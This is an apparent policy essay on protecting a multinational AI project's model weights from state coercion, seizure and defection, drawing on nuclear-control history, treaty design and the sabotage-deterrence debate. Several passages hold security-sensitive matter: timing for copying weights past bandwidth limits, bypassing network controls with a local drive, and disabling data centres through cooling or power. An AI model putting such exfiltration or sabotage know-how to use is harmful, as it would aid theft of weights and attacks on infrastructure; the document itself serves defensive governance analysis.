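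Suppliers are the hardest link to remove, because the foreign direct product rule extends American control to much foreign-made hardware. A custodian can at least store spare signing devices so that it can keep signing if new ones are banned.

### Compelled keys and secrecy orders

Several countries can force people to hand over keys. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the authorities demand a key or the decrypted information. Refusal can carry up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. The notice can also require secrecy, and warning someone else about it can carry up to five years. China's National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep its secrets.

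An investigation of one person can lead a government to demand a key that protects every customer, as happened to Lavabit, an American email service. In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor one customer, widely understood to be Edward Snowden, and obtained orders for the private key that protected everyone's connections. The owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the key on paper in tiny print. A judge fined him $5,000 a day until he provided a usable copy. He gave in after two days and then closed the company, but a secrecy order prevented him from telling his customers why.

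A founder who holds one Shamir share has less to surrender than Levison did, because one share can't unlock anything by itself. But governments can also coerce whoever makes the software. In early 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups, and Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British users. A similar order to the company that writes the custodians' signing program could expose many shares at once, which is another reason to use several programs.

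Secrecy orders are less useful to a government if the project's normal procedure makes silence noticeable. The project could send every request and every approval to all nine founders, with written reasons and the name of an engineer who can answer questions. A coerced founder could lie, but the others would at least know that somebody had asked for the weights. The signing devices should not take part in any decryption that isn't in the shared record.

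### Defences that work without bravery

Keeping a key abroad helps only if nobody within the government's reach can order its return. Microsoft fought an American warrant for emails stored in Ireland and won on appeal in 2016. Two years later Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers under American jurisdiction to produce data they control wherever they store it. A key that an American developer keeps in a Zurich vault is therefore still exposed. It is safer with an independent Swiss organisation whose staff the developer can't dismiss.

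The share is safer still if nobody can produce it alone. Germany could divide its share again among three people and require any two of them to reconstruct it. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of coercing each person, independently of the others, the chance of coercing at least two is 2.8%. If each person also has an independent one-in-ten chance of being unavailable, the chance that too few are available is also 2.8%, compared with 10% for a single holder. To protect the share from the German government, at least two of the three would have to be outside its reach. American courts generally don't jail people for failing to do something impossible, although they are less sympathetic to people who deliberately made it impossible.

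Treaties can give a custodian legal immunity. Estonia keeps backups of important state records in a data centre in Luxembourg, under a 2017 agreement that protects the site much like an embassy. Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's permission. The founders could store their shares at similarly protected sites in one another's countries. But such an agreement binds only the states that sign it. It wouldn't stop the United States from prosecuting an American technician who worked there, or from threatening the company that supplies the servers.

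A duress signal lets a coerced custodian warn the others. For example, the German officer might have two PINs that both appear to approve a request, but one secretly starts a 60-day delay. Someone standing over her couldn't tell which she had entered. But using the delay PIN after receiving a secrecy order could be a crime, so the founders shouldn't count on every officer to do it. Some companies instead regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop if they receive one. This is less risky for the individual, but a government might try to compel a company to keep publishing the statement.

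Automatic locks depend least on the people involved. Banks began fitting time locks to their vaults in the 1870s, after robbers started kidnapping cashiers and forcing them to open the safe. Threatening a cashier achieves little if the vault can't be opened before morning. The 60-day waiting period that slows colluding custodians would work similarly here. A government could force the approvals, but it would have to keep its plan hidden for the full 60 days.

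An automatic stop makes it easier for a government to force a refusal, because the government only has to make a blocking group miss one renewal. Automatic locks are therefore best used to control whether weights can be opened or published.

Combining divided shares with a waiting period is probably the strongest defence, because neither depends on a frightened official's courage. They would not have kept Fable running, since Anthropic was an American company and could comply by switching the models off. Only copies running under another country's control could have done that, and each country with a copy would then have had a chance to copy the weights.

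### Should elected governments have this power?

These defences could also protect a company when the government is right to intervene. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, voters can reasonably expect their government to stop it, even if its developer disagrees. Company directors answer to shareholders, and a foreign custodian is not accountable to anyone in the country where the harm occurs. Hegseth made a similar point about the military when he told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department.

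In its statement on the June order, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress proposes a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a right for Congress to overrule the president. It warns that under the present secret arrangement, one political party could get a powerful model before an election while the other did not.

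The objection is persuasive when a government wants to stop a model, but much less so when it wants to take one. A government that wrongly stops a model can let it restart, as happened with Fable, but one that wrongly obtains the weights keeps them even after it loses a court case or an election. A government's democratic mandate is also limited to its own country. American voters elected the president who could order Anthropic to withdraw Fable, but German voters did not elect him to decide how Germany uses its key.

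A treaty could let each host state stop the model on its own soil for 30 days if it gave the other founders its reasons. To extend the stop, the state would need the support of two more founders. No state could demand another's share, and no secrecy order could last longer than the waiting period for decryption. A government might still break these rules, but the signing devices would not help it do so.

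Judicial review alone would be too slow to protect the weights, because someone could remove a copy from the building in an afternoon. The district court's judgment against the Pentagon came six months after Hegseth's deadline, and the appeals court upheld the designation a month later.

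## When one country defects

A scheme is in the most danger when the model runs inside the defecting country. Suppose MacAskill's nine founders have built their project, with half of its 300,000 chips in the United States, and an American president decides that the model is too valuable to share. Federal officers take control of the American data centres, including the gates, electricity and network cables, and escort the foreign engineers out.

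### The first six months

The government can benefit from the seizure without copying the model. The model is already running, so officials can use it within hours to look for security flaws in foreign computers. They also have access to the American staff, who know how the system works and may face prosecution if they refuse to help.

The other founders would probably notice within minutes, because their camera feeds and logs would stop. By then the officers may have unplugged the cables that carry shutdown commands, so the founders would have to rely on licences expiring. A 30-day licence could leave the government with 29 days of unrestricted use, while a daily licence would leave it with one day at most.

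On Saturday, the other founders can withhold their signatures, move foreign customers to data centres in their own countries and make the seizure public. They can also replace any signing keys the officers might have found on the site.

If the chips need new permission each day to run, the seized ones have stopped by Sunday morning, and American engineers are trying to break the controls. If commercial enclaves are the only protection for the weights, the government can order Nvidia and Intel to help and might have a readable copy within days. The proposed tamper-resistant enclosures might protect the weights for months.

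A government with readable weights could then retrain the model. Forethought's draft treaty suggests rules to prevent the project's AI from being loyal to any one country or person, but whoever holds the weights can later train such a loyalty into it. With 150,000 unlocked chips, the government could also train a successor. The training run that took 77 days in the earlier example would take 154 days on those chips.

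### How long it takes to copy two terabytes

A link that carries 100 gigabits a second can send out two terabytes of weights in 160 seconds. If a device on the cable limits traffic to one megabit a second, sending them takes about 185 days.

The limit works well against a hacker or a dishonest employee. A thief who went undetected for ten hours would take 4.5 gigabytes, about 0.2% of the file.

It doesn't work against a government that controls the building, because an officer can bypass the cable by plugging a pocket-sized drive into the server. At five gigabytes a second, he could copy the whole model in under seven minutes. After a seizure, only encryption and the chips' own protections still protect the weights from the government.

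### Plants that balance one another

American officials planned for seizures of this kind at the start of the nuclear age. In March 1946, a panel that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed that an international authority, rather than any nation, own the world's uranium and the plants that could turn it into bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles over several countries to keep a "strategic balance". A government could still seize the plants on its soil, but this would be a clear sign that it was preparing for war, and other countries could respond. The plan was meant to prevent surprise atomic attacks.

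It never took effect. The American financier Bernard Baruch took a version with tougher penalties to the United Nations that June, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

MacAskill's plan has a similar balance. If the other eight founders shared their half of the chips equally, each would have 18,750. Together they could match the American training run in 154 days if they could link their sites efficiently. Any one of them would need more than three years alone. The balance therefore depends on eight governments staying united while the United States offers some of them a separate deal.

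The American government could also take over chips outside the project. About three quarters of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so after a break the government would have far more than half of what the two sides could use. To achieve the balance the 1946 panel wanted, the founders would have to count every large data centre in each country, including private ones.

### Keeping the code somewhere else

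Nuclear allies have also tried to separate possession of a weapon from the ability to use it. Between 1959 and 1963 Britain operated 60 American Thor missiles under a dual-key system. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, which was meant to stop either government from using the missiles alone. But both officers were on a British airfield, where British soldiers could have taken the American's key by force. A host country could seize a custodian's key in the same way if it were stored inside the data centre.

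Members of Congress who toured NATO bases in 1960 found American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft, in some cases with a single American sentry. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered Permissive Action Links for American nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. These locks are built into a weapon and keep it from arming until someone enters the right code. An ally that seized a base would have had the bombs but not the codes, which the United States kept elsewhere. Some later versions disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts.

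The locks mattered in July 2016, when part of the Turkish military attempted a coup. Turkish authorities cut off outside electricity to Incirlik air base, where the United States was thought to keep about 50 nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Turkey could interrupt power and flights, but the locks meant it couldn't readily use the bombs. The founders of an AI project would want the same protection, with locks built into the chips and the codes held in other countries.

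Ukraine is the best evidence of what happens when a country holds weapons it can't launch without another country's codes. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, but Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukrainian factories had built Soviet missiles, and many analysts thought the country's engineers could replace the controls given a year or more. That delay gave diplomats time to negotiate. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel and security assurances, and the last left in 1996. Russia broke those assurances when it seized Crimea in 2014, so a government asked to give up a seized model might want more than promises.

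A lock on model weights is much less useful once somebody has opened it, because weights can be copied. Ukraine had no duplicates of its warheads, and officials could count them as they left. A government that seized a data centre could return every drive and still keep a copy of the weights, and inspectors couldn't prove that it had kept none. A lock on a warhead allows time to recover the weapon, but the only use of the time a lock on weights allows is to persuade the government not to open it.

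An encrypted backup is like a locked bomb as long as the key is held abroad. A running model is more like a bomb whose code has been entered, because the chips must already have the key to run it.

### What the other countries can still do

The remaining founders would have five main ways to respond, which differ most in how fast they work.

| Response | When it takes effect | What it leaves the defector |
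|---|---|---|
| Off-switches | At once, or when permission runs out | Chips without the controls, and any copy already made |
| Running their own copies | At once | The model, but no monopoly on it |
| Withholding chips and machines | After two to four months | Every chip already installed |
| Trade and financial sanctions | After months or years | Everything it seized |
| Sabotage | Hours for a prepared cyberattack, longer for anything else | Copies stored elsewhere, and a reason to retaliate |

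Running their own copies is probably the most useful of these, because it works even if every lock fails. If Britain and Japan can use the same model on the day of the seizure, they can have it search their own systems for the flaws that an American copy would find. But each additional copy has to be guarded. If each country that ran the model had an independent 2% chance of leaking it every year, the yearly chance of at least one leak would be about 4% with two countries and 17% with all nine.

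Sanctions are the slowest response. The UN first imposed them on North Korea's nuclear programme in 2006, and the country carried out five more tests by 2017. Sanctions would be even harder to use against the United States, since so much of the world's trade is in dollars. MacAskill lists other threats that could persuade the United States to share control in the first place. Countries could ban their citizens from working on American AI projects, close their markets to American AI products, or develop a rival system together, as European countries did with Airbus. Founders could carry out the same threats after a seizure, but few would work within six months.

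Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to estimate when defection pays. Two blocs can keep to an agreement or race for dominance, and racing carries some risk of a catastrophe that harms both. Suppose a government values the present balance of power at 1, winning at 1.5, losing at 0 and a catastrophe at −1. If it expects a 10% chance of catastrophe and otherwise a 75% chance of winning, defection is worth

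0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.1 = 0.91

which is slightly less than staying in. If seizing the model raised its chance of winning to 95%, defection would be worth 1.18. The break-even point is about 81%.

The two values below 1 are only illustrative, but the calculation shows that the founders' responses need only keep the defector from being nearly certain of winning, even if a seizure remains possible. Foreign copies of the model do this better than penalties that arrive a year later. Responding quickly matters for the same reason. Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that only verifies behaviour to be more stable than one whose rules are built into the chips, because the other countries can abandon it as soon as they detect cheating. Honest countries might need months to free their chips from built-in rules. Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a case where a few hours of rule-breaking would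 be decisive, which they don't consider very plausible at present.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to dominate the world through AI, and they call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because each could destroy the other in return. Rivals would start with spying and cyberattacks, and could move on to damaging power supplies and, in the end, bombing data centres.

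The physical part of this threat is realistic. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The strikes interrupted the power and set off fire-suppression systems, which caused water damage. An attacker can take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips by disabling its cooling or transformers.

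Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND argue that a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged. If sabotage works 60% of the time, a government that carries on still has a 40% chance of success, while one that stops has none. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat is useful even if the race continues, because the racing state must spend money protecting its data centres and its refusal to negotiate shows everyone else what it intends. This is a reasonable defence of making the threat, but in offering it they concede that a determined government might not give in.

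Another objection is that rivals can't see enough to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes this case against MAIM, and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that AI might improve itself within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that poor visibility is a danger in any AI race. They also want states to let one another inspect their projects. The visibility objection is weaker for an open seizure, which is easier to see than a secret breakthrough. But the founders would still have to guess how much progress the defector had made after the cameras stopped transmitting.

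Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that MAIM lacks two things that made nuclear deterrence work: reliable retaliation and a way to tell who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage prevents a project from succeeding instead of punishing it afterwards. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Bombing nuclear sites can leave dangerous material unaccounted for. After the American and Israeli strikes of June 2025, inspectors could not verify the location of much of Iran's highly enriched uranium, according to DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026). Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. Model weights would be far easier to hide, and an attacker who destroyed the data centre where they were first stolen would still have to find every other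 cluster able to run them.

The greatest danger is escalation. A country might attack too early because of bad intelligence, or the target might treat an attack on a data centre as the start of a war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Hendrycks and Khoja think such dangers come from the race itself and that clear warnings and agreed steps would reduce them. They are probably right that rivals would consider sabotage even if nobody had named the strategy, but it is much less clear that announcing the threat makes a mistaken attack less likely.

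Sabotage is also impractical for MacAskill's founding countries. New Zealand and Germany won't bomb sites in Virginia, and Britain and Japan depend on American protection. China and Russia have the means and fewer reasons to hold back, so the threat might come mainly from countries with no key to the model. Chips that stop working without foreign permission are more practical for the founders. Aarne and Petrie describe a less explosive variant of MAIM in which each bloc can disable much of the others' computing power.

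### How well MacAskill's safeguards would hold

MacAskill's plan puts half the chips in the United States because he doubts the country would join otherwise, and because electricity is usually cheaper there. Splitting the model weights would protect stored models well, but the kill switches would protect running models only if the chips shut down automatically when foreign approval expired. The plan doesn't specify that they would.

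The voting rules would also protect a defector. Forethought's draft treaty treats enforcing the project's agreements as a major decision, which needs two thirds of the votes. The United States has 52%, so it could legally veto any penalty for a seizure it carried out itself. The founders could easily fix this by suspending a member's votes whenever inspectors lose access to a data centre on its soil.

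The chips outside the United States, half of the total, are therefore the most dependable safeguard, as long as their data centres already run the model. If those data centres had only an encrypted backup, six of the eight remaining founders would have to supply their keys before anyone could use it, perhaps while the US government was threatening them. The founders should always keep at least two foreign data centres ready to serve the newest model, even though this raises the risk of a leak.

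Moving the most capable models out of the United States would do more. American users could send their questions to Canada or Japan with little delay. But Americans have the same fear about other countries. Brookings warns that host governments could compel companies to hand over data, and could gain a hold over American decisions that would be hard to escape. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes a neutral data centre that all sides can check among its options, but for the purpose of verifying agreements. A neutral country could protect such a site from lawsuits more easily than from military force.

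These safeguards would probably deter an undecided president, because they make the gain uncertain and the breach public, but they are much less likely to stop one who has prepared. MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project, partly because he now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would bring fairly modest gains. If the gains are modest, a seizure would be worth less, and slow responses such as withholding chips would have time to work.

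### Preparing to leave without saying so

A government that plans to defect next year has good reasons to behave well until then. It can use the time to store spare parts, build its own power supply, move its citizens into the most important jobs and learn how to break the chips' protections. Much of this would look like normal management. Forethought's proposal would leave day-to-day decisions to the United States, so American officials could approve most of these steps without asking anyone.

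A thief could also copy the model slowly. If monitoring forced him to hide the copy in a tenth of the one-megabit link's traffic, he would need about five years, and the model would be out of date long before he finished.

Other countries can detect some preparations for defection. Harack and colleagues note that satellites and intelligence work can broadly reveal a state's investment in chips and power, but can't reliably show what its computers are doing. A chipmaking country could also resume making chips that lack the agreed controls. Aarne and Petrie see this as a gradual exit that would give the other countries time to react if they were watching the factories.

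A country can benefit from staying in a treaty while avoiding its inspectors, as Iran shows. In July 2025 its president signed a law suspending inspectors' access until Iran's nuclear sites were secure. Shahin Modarres, a security analyst quoted by DW, thinks this suits Iran better than leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), because it keeps other countries uncertain without Iran openly declaring an intention. An AI treaty should limit how long a member can do this. If inspectors can't enter a data centre for, say, 72 hours, its chips should lose their permission to operate unless a quorum of the other founders votes to extend it.

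### Leaving by the rules

A country may also want to leave for honest reasons, such as cost or a new government with different priorities. The NPT lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, as the Arms Control Association's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* explains. The member must give three months' notice and its reasons, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

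North Korea used this clause twice. It gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that only one day of the old notice remained. It had already expelled the inspectors and removed their seals from its nuclear complex at Yongbyon, where it had a reactor and spent fuel containing plutonium. In 2006 it tested a bomb. DW notes that some UN documents still call its status uncertain, but that status made no practical difference because the treaty provided no way to take back what North Korea had built as a member.

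A notice period is also a dangerous time. Behrooz Bayat, a former consultant to the IAEA, told DW that other governments would almost certainly take an Iranian withdrawal as a sign of interest in a bomb, which could lead to more military action. He thinks the threat to leave is more useful to Iran than leaving. Members of Iran's parliament were still debating withdrawal in mid-November, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

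MacAskill's draft treaty has no exit clause. Under the usual rules of international law, a country can leave a treaty without one only if the members meant to allow withdrawal or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw, and it must give a year's notice. Omitting the clause may not make the project safer, because a government that has no lawful way to leave has one less reason to avoid leaving unlawfully.

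A better treaty would let any founder leave on a year's notice. On the day of the notice, the project would stop running its newest models in that country, and the other founders would reshare the key among themselves and re-encrypt the stored weights. Over the following year, inspectors would check that the project's chips either left the country or stayed with working controls. The leaving country would get its investment back in instalments from an account held in several other countries, and would lose whatever remained if it seized a data centre or blocked an inspection. The United States, with 52% of the shares, could have hundreds of billions of dollars at stake if the project reached the size MacAskill has in mind. The money would give a president who merely disliked the project a reason to leave without taking the model, though it wouldn't stop one who expected to control superintelligence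 within a month.
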